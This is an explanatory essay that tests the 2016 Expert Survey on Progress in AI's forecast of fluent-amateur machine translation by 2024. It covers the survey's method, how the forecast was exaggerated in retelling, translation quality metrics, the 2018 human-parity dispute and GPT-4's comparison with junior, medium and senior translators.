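# The 2016 forecast that AI would translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2024

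## What the 2016 survey asked and how its answer can be tested

Researchers have worked since the 1950s on machine translation, the use of computers to translate text between human languages. By 2016, hundreds of millions of people used it through free services such as Google Translate. That year, a group of social scientists and AI researchers asked specialists in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, when computers would translate about as well as an ordinary bilingual person. The specialists' combined forecast was a 50% chance that this would happen by about 2024.

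The question was one item in the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran the survey with three colleagues from Oxford and Yale. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they report contacting 1,634 researchers who had papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Most respondents worked in universities. Respondents had spent less time in the field than a sample of those who did not reply (8.6 years on average against 11.1), a difference that Grace and colleagues call small.

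Much of the questionnaire concerned broader questions, such as when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Translation was one of 32 narrower tasks, which the survey called milestones. Each respondent saw four of these, drawn at random, or about 44 people per task, and 42 answered the one on translation. The tasks were assigned regardless of what respondents worked on, so there is no reason to think that many of the 42 knew much about translation. The questionnaire was also meant to be answered quickly. Its opening page, in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, estimates 12 minutes for the whole thing and asks for "current best guesses".

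### The milestone and its conditions

To meet the milestone, a system must translate about as well as a person who is "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation". It must do so "for most types of text, and for most popular languages", including languages "known to be difficult, like Czech, Chinese and Arabic".

The human standard is a fluent amateur, such as someone who grew up speaking Arabic at home and English at school and has never translated for a living. This person understands the original and writes natural sentences in the other language, but may follow the original's sentence structure too closely, translate the same technical term in two ways, or lose the humour in a joke. A good professional does better on all of these. The survey used an expert standard in a neighbouring question, where the machine must translate a newly discovered language as well as "a team of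 human experts", using a single document available in both languages. Respondents gave that a 50% chance of happening within 16.6 years, about twice as long as for the fluent-amateur milestone.

"Most types of text" rules out a system that handles only news reports, the usual material of translation research, but it does not require success with poetry or patents. "Most popular languages" excludes most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, which have few speakers and little written text. It leaves open how many languages count as popular, and whether a system must translate between any two of them or only to and from English. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* lists the milestone among tasks that are "relatively well specified". That seems fair, since many AI forecasting questions are far vaguer, but careful people could still disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

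The survey counted a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs" could implement it within a year if it chose to. Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to. A system that appears up to a year after the forecast date can therefore still meet the forecast. Suppose a leading lab shows a system in mid-2025 that meets every other condition. If the lab needed less than a year of work from mid-2024 to build it, the task was already feasible in mid-2024, and the forecast's date holds. This argument fails only if the lab depended on something it could not have produced itself, such as another group's discovery or a new generation of chips.

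The definition also makes the forecast harder to refute, because the milestone counts as met if a lab could have built the system, even if none did. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed the same kind of researchers in 2019, dropped "feasible" for this reason. It asked when a milestone would be achieved and made public, which an outsider can check more easily. The difference matters less for translation, since large companies have had strong commercial reasons to build the best system they can and release it. The milestone also sets no limit on cost, so a slow and expensive translator would pass. The survey's question about machines doing every task, by contrast, required them to be cheaper than human workers.

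### From 42 answers to the year 2024

The group's answer of 2024 was calculated from individual responses, and it depends on how the survey asked the question.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives two versions of the question, and each respondent saw one. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents said in how many years the task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they said how likely it was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The paper's own description of the method has 25 instead of 20, apparently by mistake.) In both versions, respondents gave three points on a curve that shows the probability rising over time, so a person with settled views would give points on the same curve either way.

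To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues turned each person's three points into a full curve. They used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times with two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, and chose for each respondent the pair that came closest to the three answers by least squares. They then averaged the curves of all respondents, across both framings. With $F_i(t)$ for the probability that person $i$ gives to the task being feasible within $t$ years, the aggregate forecast is

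$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t).$$

For the milestone, $n$ is 42 and the average reaches 50% at 8 years. Counting from mid-2016, that gives mid-2024.

One worked curve shows what the fitting does. It is an illustration and not one of the survey's own fits. Take the median answers in the fixed-probabilities framing, which were 3, 7 and 15 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. A gamma distribution with shape 3 and scale 2.6 years comes close to them. For that shape the formula is simple:

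$$F(t)=1-e^{-x}\left(1+x+\frac{x^2}{2}\right),\qquad x=\frac{t}{2.6}.$$

At 7 years, $x$ is about 2.69 and $F$ is 0.50. The curve reaches 10% at about 2.9 years and 90% at about 13.8 years. The table compares the curve with the median answers from both framings.

| Years from mid-2016 | Median answer, fixed-probabilities framing | Median answer, fixed-years framing | Illustrative curve |
|---|---|---|---|
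| 3 | 10% | | 11% |
| 7 | 50% | | 50% |
| 10 | | 50% | 74% |
| 15 | 90% | | 93% |
| 20 | | 65% | 98% |
| 50 | | 94.5% | almost 100% |

Respondents typically gave the milestone even odds within 7 years (by 2023) under the fixed-probabilities framing and within 10 years (by 2026) under the fixed-years framing. That three-year gap is small, but the forecasts differ more at later dates. The typical respondent in the fixed-probabilities group was 90% sure of the milestone by 2031, while the typical respondent in the fixed-years group was only 65% sure of it by 2036. The probability that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date moves later, so no single curve fits both groups.

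The same pattern appeared for other tasks. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, notes that people gave later forecasts whenever the survey asked for probabilities by a certain year instead of years for a certain probability. In Grace (2017), *When do ML Researchers Think Specific Tasks will be Automated?*, the median respondent considered 28 of the 32 tasks more likely than not within ten years under one framing and 16 under the other. Grace took this as a sign that the guesses were "not super reliable", though better than nothing. The paper reports no clear evidence on which framing produces more accurate forecasts, so the team averaged the two. The year 2024 therefore combines forecasts from groups of perhaps 20 people each, and reaching the milestone in 2023 or 2025 should count about the same as reaching it in 2024.

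Answers varied even more between individuals than between framings. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues recontacted people who had answered the first survey, and they reported the 2016 answers of nine who had seen the translation question in the fixed-probabilities framing. For a 50% chance, the nine answers ranged from 3 to 40 years, with a median of 5 and a mean of 12.6. For a 90% chance, one person gave 5 years and another gave 100.

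Averaging the curves limits the effect of a single extreme answer. Someone who expects the milestone in 40 years gives almost no probability to the first eight, and a still later date would barely change that, though it would raise the mean of the predicted dates. Sceptics still affect the result: if a quarter of the group gave the first eight years almost no chance, the other three quarters would have to average about 67% for the aggregate forecast to reach 50%. Zhang and colleagues prefer to use the median fitted shape and the median fitted scale, which they consider less sensitive to outliers and probably more accurate. They also point out that a gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that the milestone may never be reached. This hardly matters for translation, since very few people in 2016 can have thought it impossible.

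### How the claim grew in retelling

A table at the back of the paper labels the task "Translate (vs. amateur human)", but the abstract doesn't mention amateurs. It says researchers predict that AI "will outperform humans in many activities in the next ten years", and its first example is translating languages by 2024. The survey question asked only about translating "about as good as" a bilingual person unskilled at translation, and the forecast gave an even chance that a lab could do this by 2024.

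The caption under the paper's main chart goes further and describes every milestone shown as matching or surpassing "human expert/professional performance". This is wrong for translation, as the table cited in the caption shows, and for speech transcription, where the question asked for the level of a typical human. Neither sentence changed when Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) published *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* in a journal a year later.

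Many people encountered the forecast in this stronger form. The Centre for the Governance of AI's page on *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* ranks it 16th among the most discussed articles of 2017 on Altmetric, a service that counts mentions of research, and AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* lists 23 outlets and blogs that covered the survey. The Independent repeated the abstract almost word for word, with no mention of amateurs. It also reported that 10% of the experts expected machines to surpass people at every task within nine years, but the aggregate forecast gave that outcome a 10% probability. A World Economic Forum article (2017) said more cautiously that translation "could outpace human performance by 2024", and that the study rested on the responses of 352 AI researchers. That figure is correct for the survey as a whole, but the date for translation came from 42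 of them.

The trade press read more closely. Slator, a news site for the translation industry, quoted the question in full and stressed that 2024 was the date for amateur translation. Some years later Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI, also kept the right standard. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, gives the task as translating as well as "a fluent but non-expert human", though with the date 2023, because he used the median answer from the fixed-probabilities framing instead of the aggregate forecast. (A repeat of the survey in 2022 moved that median to 2027.)

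Someone who checks the abstract's version of the forecast will look for machines that beat professional translators. If they find none, they may call the forecast a failure, even though that evidence is irrelevant to the question the 42 people answered, which was about translating as well as a fluent amateur.

### Comparing machine and human translations

The survey did not say how to measure translation quality. The most direct test would give the same texts to a machine and several fluent amateurs, and have competent judges compare the translations without knowing who or what produced them. Researchers have seldom done this. Their usual human benchmark is a reference translation of each test text, most often made by a professional. For most of the evidence, this means that a machine that equals a good professional on some kind of text has easily passed the amateur standard for that kind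 of text, but one that falls short may or may not have passed it.

The cheapest method is BLEU, an automatic score that a team at IBM introduced in 2002. It needs no judges and measures how much a machine's output overlaps with a reference translation. BLEU calculates the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty for output that is too short. Scores range from 0 to 100.

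Suppose the reference translation is "The committee rejected the proposal on Monday", and a machine writes "The committee turned down the proposal on Monday", which is just as good. The reference contains 6 of the machine's 8 words, 4 of its 7 word pairs, 2 of its 6 three-word sequences and 1 of its 5 four-word sequences. The geometric mean of those shares is 0.41, which gives a BLEU score of 41. A second machine writes "The committee rejected the proposal on Sunday" and scores 81, despite getting the day wrong. Such accidents partly cancel over thousands of sentences, and researchers used BLEU successfully for years to tell whether a change had improved a system. But because BLEU measures resemblance to one person's wording, a fluent amateur who paraphrased freely could easily score below a machine that had learned to write like the reference. A high BLEU score therefore cannot show whether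 a machine has reached an amateur's level.

In direct assessment, a human rater sees a translation next to either the original or a reference translation and moves a slider between 0 and 100 to show how well it conveys the meaning. Some raters are stricter than others, so the organisers usually rescale each person's scores to a common average and spread before combining them. They can also include a human translation as one more system, which makes it easy to compare with the mach、translations. A rater who spends only a few seconds on each sentence, or sees it without the sentences around it, will notice a garbled clause but can miss a pronoun that refers to the wrong person or a term that changes halfway down the page. If raters miss enough of these differences, a machine and a careful human translator will get the same average score.

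Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is slower and more exacting. Trained annotators, often professional translators, read the text in order and mark each error's type (a mistranslation, an omission, bad grammar, the wrong style) and severity. Each error adds penalty points, and the translation with the lowest total is rated best. In one common scheme, a minor error adds 1 point and a major error, one that could mislead the reader, adds 5.

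For example, a machine and a fluent amateur might each translate a 100-word medicine leaflet. The machine's version reads smoothly, with two slightly odd word choices, but gives the wrong dose. That is one major error and two minor ones, for 7 penalty points. The amateur writes six clumsy phrases but gets every fact right, for 6 points, and wins despite making twice as many errors. If a major error counted for 3 points instead of 5, the machine would win with 5 points to the amateur's 6. MQM therefore still relies on judgement, but others can see and dispute that judgement, and a table of errors is much more informative than an average of slider positions.

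In mid-2016, when the respondents made their guesses, any of these methods would have left little doubt that machines had not reached the milestone. Google Translate still used phrase-based translation, which cuts a sentence into short runs of words, looks up likely renderings in a huge table learned from existing translations, and joins them in the order that seems most natural. Between close, well-documented languages such as Spanish and English, the output was often understandable and sometimes usable. With Chinese, Arabic or Czech, it regularly scrambled the word order or confused who did what to whom, and a fluent amateur would have translated almost any page better.

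## 2016 to 2021: neural translation and the dispute over human parity

Phrase-based translation did not last long after the survey closed. About three months later, in September 2016, Google announced a system that instead used neural machine translation, in which a single neural network learns to translate from pairs of source and translated sentences. Researchers had published the main ideas in 2014 and 2015, so some of the 42 respondents probably had them in mind when they answered.

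### How neural machine translation works

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with an encoder that reads the source sentence, a decoder that writes the translation, and an attention module that connects them. The program first splits the text into common word fragments, so "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud". With about 32,000 fragments, the system can spell any word, including names that were not in its training data.

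The encoder goes through the fragments in order and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. It keeps a running record of what it has processed, so the vector for a word also reflects the words around it. The lowest layer of Google's encoder processed each sentence in both directions, because the meaning of a word can depend on a later one.

The decoder writes one fragment at a time. At each step it gives every fragment in its vocabulary a probability, based on the source sentence $X$ and on what it has written so far. The probability of a whole translation $Y$ with $N$ fragments is the product of these steps:

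$$P(Y\mid X)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},X).$$

Since the likeliest first word can lead to a poor sentence, the program keeps several partial translations going and chooses among the finished ones.

Attention tells the decoder which part of the source matters for the next word. The network gives each source vector $\mathbf{x}_t$ a score $s_t$ that depends on the decoder's current state, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes the weighted average $\mathbf{a}$ to the decoder:

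$$p_t=\frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},\qquad \mathbf{a}=\sum_t p_t\,\mathbf{x}_t.$$

Suppose the source is the Spanish phrase "la casa blanca" and the decoder has written "the". If the three Spanish words score 0, 1 and 3 (invented numbers), their weights are 4%, 11% and 84%. The decoder then receives mostly information about "blanca" and is likely to write "white". At the next step the weight moves to "casa", so the English word order comes out right without a hand-written rule about adjectives.

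All of this comes from training. The training program goes through millions of sentence pairs and, for each one, adjusts the network slightly to make the human translation more probable.

A phrase-based system chooses the rendering of each phrase with little regard for the rest of the sentence. A neural system can use any part of the sentence for every word it writes, and *Transforming machine translation* (Popel, Tomkova and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the main reason for the jump in quality. Earlier neural systems had still performed worse than the best phrase-based ones when both had very large amounts of data. They were slow, handled rare words poorly and sometimes left out part of the sentence. Google addressed these problems with faster chips, word fragments and a penalty for translations that neglected some of the source words.

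In 2017 another Google team introduced the Transformer, the design behind almost every later system in this section. It drops the running record and lets every word look directly at every other word, a step known as self-attention. From each word's vector the network computes a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with the keys of all the words, and the better the match, the more of that word's value it mixes in. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and keys of length $d_k$, the whole step is

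$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where softmax is the same conversion of scores into weights as before. In one sentence that Popel and colleagues examined, "magazine" attended strongly to "gun", and the system correctly chose the Czech word for an ammunition holder over the word for a periodical. The decoder still writes one fragment at a time. In training, however, the computer can process all the words of a sentence at once, which cut training from months on a cluster to days on one machine.

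The systems of 2016 to 2018 translated each sentence separately, a limitation that became central to the later dispute.

### Google's test against bilingual people

Wu and colleagues compared the new system with Google's phrase-based one and with human translations in six directions. For each direction they drew 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. Raters fluent in both languages saw the three translations side by side and scored each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

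| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Gap between neural and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 0.076 |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 0.201 |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 0.393 |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 0.185 |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 0.061 |
| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 0.373 |

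Google publicized the system as cutting translation errors by 60%. That figure measures how much the new system narrowed the gap between the old system's scores and those of human translators, because raters scored the translations and did not count errors. The gap narrowed by between 58%, for English to Chinese, and 87%, for English to Spanish.

The paper describes the human translators only as fluent in both languages, mentions no professional training, and suggests that their proficiency varied. This makes them close to the survey's fluent amateur, and so an unusually relevant comparison. The neural system nearly matched them between English and Spanish or French, at least on short sentences without context. It remained clearly behind in Chinese, which the survey names as a difficult language. The paper also warns that raters did not always fully understand a sentence taken out of its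 article, so some may have missed mistakes.

### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that it had closed the gap with human translation in Chinese as well. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defines human parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for a machine's translations of a test set and their scores for human translations. The weakness of this definition is that a test too small or too noisy to detect a difference will also produce "parity".

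The test set came from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly event where research groups compare their systems on news articles. Microsoft's best entry combined the output of nine networks. The human translation, which Microsoft describes as professional, came from a commercial vendor whose translators were told to work from scratch. The raters were bilingual crowd workers, people hired online for small tasks. They rated single sentences by direct assessment, in random order and with the Chinese original in view.

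The machine translation averaged 69.0 out of 100 and the vendor's translation 68.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Google Translate output corrected by people scored 67.3, WMT's reference translation 62.1, and uncorrected Google Translate output 54.1.

These averages combine three rounds of rating on one sample of sentences. The team also ran the test on three other samples, and each time the vendor's human translation scored above every Microsoft system, though the margin was not significant in any single sample. Hassan and colleagues did not pool the samples because doing so might have distorted the standardised scores.

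Microsoft also claimed that its system was significantly better than "crowd-sourced non-professional translations". This is weak evidence that the system had reached the milestone of translating as well as an amateur fluent in both languages because, according to the same paper, many crowd workers have only a rudimentary grasp of one of the languages and often paste in machine output.

### The replies: whole documents, other raters, original Chinese

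Microsoft had released its data, and within months two groups of researchers used the same translations to repeat the comparison under different conditions.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) hired professional translators to choose between the vendor's translation and Microsoft's. Four raters saw the Chinese source and judged which version conveyed its meaning better. Another four saw only the translations and judged which was better English. Both groups rated isolated sentences and complete articles.

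| What raters judged | Preferred human | Preferred machine | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| English, single sentences | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| English, whole articles | 50% | 22% | 29% |

Even professionals showed no significant preference when judging the meaning of single sentences, in line with Microsoft's result. They significantly preferred the human translation in the other three conditions. One six-sentence article about an app shows why context matters. The human translator always gave the app's name as "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

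*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found another problem in the test set. Only half of its 2,001 sentences were originally written in Chinese. The rest came from English articles that WMT's translators had translated into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more regular than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate.

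Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers read 503 sentences in order and ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of each. Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. On text originally written in English, Microsoft's scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

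The result also depended on the raters' expertise. On the Chinese originals, the professionals rated the human translation much higher than the machine translation (2.25 to 1.20). The non-professionals rated it only slightly higher (1.32 to 0.94), and that difference was not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more often, but there were only two of them, so this part of the result is uncertain.

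Together, the two replies refute the claim that the machine matched the vendor's translators on Chinese news. Whether it also fell short of a fluent amateur depends on how good those translators were. Toral and colleagues found errors such as "Take a look of" in the vendor's English and suspected an inexperienced translator or badly corrected machine output. If they were right, the machine lost to someone not much better than an amateur, which would put it below the milestone. But their examples come from the half of the test set that had already been translated from English into poor Chinese, so they may not represent the vendor's work fairly. And professionals who read whole articles still thought the machine conveyed the meaning better in 37% of cases, so a comparison with real amateurs in 2018 could have been close.

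### English to Czech

Czech is another language the survey names as difficult. At WMT's 2018 competition, CUBBITT, a system from Charles University in Prague, scored significantly higher than the reference translation by a professional agency. CUBBITT is a Transformer with extra training data made by backtranslation, in which an older system translates Czech news into English and the new one learns to recover the original Czech. This gives it far more well-written Czech to learn from than existing translations could provide.

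WMT's raters had seen sentences without context, so Popel and colleagues ran a new comparison to address the objections raised in 2018. They used only articles originally written in English, let raters see the whole article, and recruited both professional translators and other Czechs with excellent English as raters. The human translations still came from the agency.

Both groups of raters preferred CUBBITT for meaning, the non-professionals by 52% of sentences to 26% for the agency and the professionals by 49% to 33%. Both preferred the agency for fluency, the professionals by 64% to 23%. On overall quality, the non-professionals were almost evenly split (41% for CUBBITT, 38% for the agency), while the professionals preferred the agency by 56% to 32%. CUBBITT made fewer errors of omission, addition and grammar, but more errors from ignoring the surrounding sentences, which affected 11.7%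 of its output and 5.2% of the agency's.

CUBBITT's lead in conveying meaning may be partly due to how the agency translated. Many of the agency's errors were additions and omissions, which some translators make deliberately so that a text reads better. The next year, WMT told its translators not to add or remove information, and showed raters the context. On that new set of articles, the human translation outscored CUBBITT, 91.2 points to 86.9.

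Even so, this is the best evidence from before 2020 that a machine could translate some kind of text as well as a fluent amateur. An amateur would probably misread the English at least as often as a paid agency translator, and would write less polished Czech. So a system that ordinary bilingual readers rate as equal to the agency has very likely passed the amateur at translating news from English into Czech. News is a small part of what the milestone covers, and CUBBITT did worse on articles about sport and entertainment than on those about business and politics.

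### Counting the errors of 2020

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google (2021) then applied a more demanding method to the best systems of WMT 2020. Professional translators rated the output with MQM, and three of them checked each passage, usually a sentence, with the full document in view. The human translations were again WMT's professional references.

From English to German, the two standard references averaged 0.75 and 0.91 penalty points per passage, and the best machine translation averaged 2.02. Major errors, which carried 5 points each, occurred roughly once every 23 passages in the better human translation and once every five or six in the machine translation. From Chinese to English, the human translations averaged 3.43 and 3.62 points and the best machine translation 5.03. Mistranslated words and phrases made up most of the difference.

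WMT's own raters, by contrast, had ranked last the only human translation they scored for Chinese to English, behind eight machines. Those raters were crowd workers who compared each translation with another reference translation, without seeing the Chinese original. For English to German, a mixed group of researchers and translators ranked a deliberately free human translation below all seven machines, but the professional annotators ranked it above them all. Inexpert raters seem to reward literal translations, which are easy to check. This casts doubt on any parity claim that depends on such raters, including Microsoft's.

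Freitag and colleagues conclude that machine translation was "still far from human parity". That holds for parity with professionals, but no amateur took part, so the results only show how badly an amateur would have to translate for the machine to do better. From Chinese to English, someone who collected about 50% more penalty points than a professional would have tied with the best system. An untrained bilingual person would plausibly do at least that badly on formal Chinese government news, which made up much of the test set. From English to German, the amateur would need well over twice the professional's points, and it is less clear that one would do that badly. The free human version, which linguists had produced by rewording existing references as much as possible, collected 1.41 points, so competent people can differ by a factor of nearly two.

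### What researchers expected in 2019

In the autumn of 2019, after the parity dispute, Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers the translation question again, with the stricter "achieved and made public" wording. Nineteen new respondents gave a median of 5 years until a 50% chance of reaching the milestone, which again points to 2024. Microsoft had announced human parity more than a year earlier, so the typical respondent evidently did not think the announcement showed that the milestone had been reached.

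Nine people from the 2016 survey also answered again. Their median was 10 years, or 2029, compared with the 5 years that recontacted respondents had given in 2016. The stricter wording could explain part of the delay, and a median of nine answers shifts easily. But the delay runs against the wider trend in the survey, in which new respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 group for 13 of 18 milestones.

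In their results, published in 2022, Zhang and colleagues listed two milestones from the 2016 survey that AI had reached by the start of 2022: Atari games and poker. They did not count translation, though they thought that several other milestones might already be feasible.

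## 2022 to 2024: language models compared with amateur and professional translators

In February 2023, more than a year before the forecast date, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities published *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, the first public scoring of the survey. The researcher judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, not including translation. The experts had expected about 9 by then.

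The post gives the reasons for each verdict in an appendix, and its author calls the verdicts somewhat subjective. The verdict on this forecast seems right, because in early 2023 there was little evidence that a machine could match a fluent amateur on most types of text in most popular languages. Even the strongest result in a machine's favour, from English to Czech, covered only news.

The score that the post gives the experts for this milestone is less reliable than the verdict. The post uses the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if not). February 2023 was about 6.5 years after the survey. Because "feasible" allowed a lab up to a year to build the system, the author checked what the experts had forecast for 5.5 years. Their median answers in the fixed-probabilities framing were 10% at 3 years and 50%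 at 7, with nothing in between. The author rounded down to 10%, which gives a squared error of 0.01, almost a perfect score. A straight line between the two answers gives a different result:

$$p=0.10+0.40\times\frac{5.5-3}{7-3}=0.35,\qquad (0.35-0)^2\approx 0.12.$$

The illustrative gamma curve for the same medians also reaches 35% at 5.5 years.

The author warns that rounding down is unfair to the experts, but on translation it improved their score. If the verdict was wrong and the milestone was already feasible, their error would be 0.81 with rounding and 0.42 without. Reversing this verdict would raise the post's average error over all 32 milestones from 0.21 to about 0.235, still slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

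The verdict is also weak evidence against the forecast, since the experts themselves thought it more likely than not that the milestone would still be unmet at that point. It also predates GPT-4, which OpenAI released a month later. Replying to a reader, the author agreed that GPT-4's abilities seemed to exist already in February 2023, but left the post unchanged because the post counted only what labs had made public. The survey's definition of "feasible" doesn't require a capability to be public. If GPT-4 met the milestone, it was feasible by early 2023 at the latest, more than a year ahead of the forecast.

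### How a language model comes to translate

OpenAI did not build GPT-4, a large language model, specifically to translate. It trained the model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, and then to follow instructions. Most of the languages GPT-4 can translate each make up very little of such writing. *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (Yan, Yan et al., 2024) cites figures for its predecessor, GPT-3, whose training words were 0.19% Russian, 0.10% Chinese and 0.005% Hindi.

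Some of a language model's training text contains translations, such as bilingual web pages, language lessons and novels that explain a foreign phrase. To predict the second half of such a passage well, the model has to translate the first half. But most of what it learns about each language comes from ordinary text. Language models use some of the same internal features for an idea in different languages, so what a model learns about diabetes from English text can help it with a Hindi sentence about diabetes.

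A language model writes its translation one fragment at a time, as the decoder of 2016 did, but the source text is now part of a longer input that can include an instruction, a few sample translations, a glossary or the previous ten pages. The added context helps with the errors that had let professionals tell machine translations from human ones in 2018. For example, translating "it" into German or Czech requires the gender of a noun that may be two sentences back, and translating "you" into German is easier if the translator knows whether the speakers are friends, so a system that sees one sentence at a time has to guess.

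Yan and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 translated whole documents better than commercial products and specialised document systems. Not every language model has this advantage. *NiuTrans.LMT* (2025) reports that whole documents remain hard for translation systems based on language models, probably because developers tune most of them on single sentences.

### GPT-4 against three grades of translator

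The study by Yan and colleagues is the closest to the milestone's human standard because it grades the human translators by skill. GPT-4 and translators from one company, the Lan-Bridge Group, translated the same 1,600 sentences, 200 for each of eight tasks. Six tasks covered both directions between English and Chinese, English and Russian, and Chinese and Hindi. The other two covered technology and biomedical news from Chinese into English. All the sentences were originally written in the source language, and the translators could not use machine help.

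The company graded its translators by education, experience and tests. A typical junior was a graduate student of the target language with a year or two in the industry. A medium-level translator had three to five years of experience or was a native speaker of the target language. Seniors had at least ten years of experience, a professional certificate and near-perfect marks in the company's own assessments. The company had no juniors for Chinese or Hindi.

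Yan and colleagues prompted GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) with a one-line instruction. For comparison, they included Seamless, a conventional neural translation system from Meta. In each task, two experts marked errors using MQM without knowing who had produced each translation, and two more experts then reviewed the marks.

| Translator | Minor errors | Major errors | Minor + 3 × major |
|---|---|---|---|
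| Seamless | 29.52 | 17.35 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4 | 20.43 | 3.71 | 31.6 |
| Junior | 18.19 | 3.27 | 28.0 |
| Medium | 20.19 | 3.30 | 30.1 |
| Senior | 12.04 | 1.83 | 17.5 |

In these scores, an error that covers half a sentence counts for more than one that covers a single word. The last column gives a major error three times the weight of a minor one, as Yan and colleagues do when they group errors by type. On that measure, GPT-4 scored 13% worse than the juniors, 5% worse than the medium group and 80% worse than the seniors.

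Yan and colleagues call GPT-4 comparable to junior and medium translators. The overall figures support this, but the detailed results are more mixed. The next table adds together their scores for accuracy and fluency. Readers can compare translators within each row, but the scores are on a different scale from those in the table above.

| Texts | GPT-4 | Junior | Medium | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
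| English and Russian, both directions | 29.9 | 25.7 | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| English and Chinese, both directions | 64.6 | 70.2 | 60.6 | 20.0 |
| Chinese and Hindi, both directions | 67.2 | | 81.9 | 60.6 |
| Chinese to English, news | 33.6 | 23.6 | 19.7 | 13.5 |
| Chinese to English, technology | 65.6 | 54.2 | 52.5 | 20.4 |
| Chinese to English, biomedicine | 24.7 | 16.9 | 21.4 | 9.2 |

When translating from Chinese into English, GPT-4 scored between 21% and 47% worse than the juniors in all three subject areas. It did slightly better than them when both directions were combined, so it was presumably stronger when translating into Chinese. It also beat the medium translators between Chinese and Hindi, even though Hindi made up a tiny share of GPT-3's training text. Between English and Russian, the juniors scored better than the seniors, and even Seamless (29.4) did as well as the seniors. Either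 those sentences were so easy that weak translators did as well as good ones, or the annotators' marks were too noisy to show the difference.

A pilot also showed signs of noise. Six experts each chose between GPT-4's and a professional's translations of 40 Chinese passages. On average, they preferred GPT-4's for 15.5 passages, but most pairs of experts agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only one expert showed a statistically significant preference for the professional's translations.

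An earlier version of the study, *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024), also reached different conclusions. It placed GPT-4 behind medium-level translators, and behind Seamless between Chinese and Hindi. The two versions give identical figures for agreement between annotators, so the team probably used the same marks but changed how it added them up. Both versions show GPT-4 far behind senior translators, but the data do not seem to settle exactly where it ranks relative to the lower grades.

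### From a junior professional to a fluent amateur

No amateurs took part in the study. A junior translator with a language degree and a year of paid practice probably translates technical and medical texts better than an amateur with neither, because training and the habit of looking things up matter most for those texts. A machine close to the junior's level has therefore probably passed the amateur's level on them.

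The assumption that a junior translator is at least as good as the milestone's amateur is less safe for everyday language. The amateur has no training in translation but is fluent in both languages, and a junior translator may not be fluent in both. The company treated being a native speaker of the target language as grounds for its medium grade, which suggests that few juniors were native speakers. A Chinese graduate who learned English at university may know a good deal about translation and still write stiffer English than someone who grew up with both languages. Translators who are less fluent can also misunderstand the source text. One source sentence described a sports player, Daley, "entering his 2nd year", and a human translator took Daley for a two-year-old child. A fluent English speaker would be unlikely to make that mistake, and GPT-4 translated the phrase literally and did not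 make it.

GPT-4 had the opposite weakness. It translated "the Safer Transport Command", a police unit, as if it were a command centre for safer traffic. Human translators tend to look up names they do not recognise, and an amateur with internet access could do the same.

From Chinese into English, GPT-4 would match a fluent amateur only if the amateur did between 21% and 47% worse than a junior translator. Seniors had about half the juniors' errors or fewer in most of the comparisons, so skill can make a difference of that size. But the medium translators did not reliably beat the juniors, so it is hard to guess how much worse an untrained person would do. GPT-4 was probably about as good as a fluent amateur on the texts in this study, though the evidence is weakest for informal writing translated into English.

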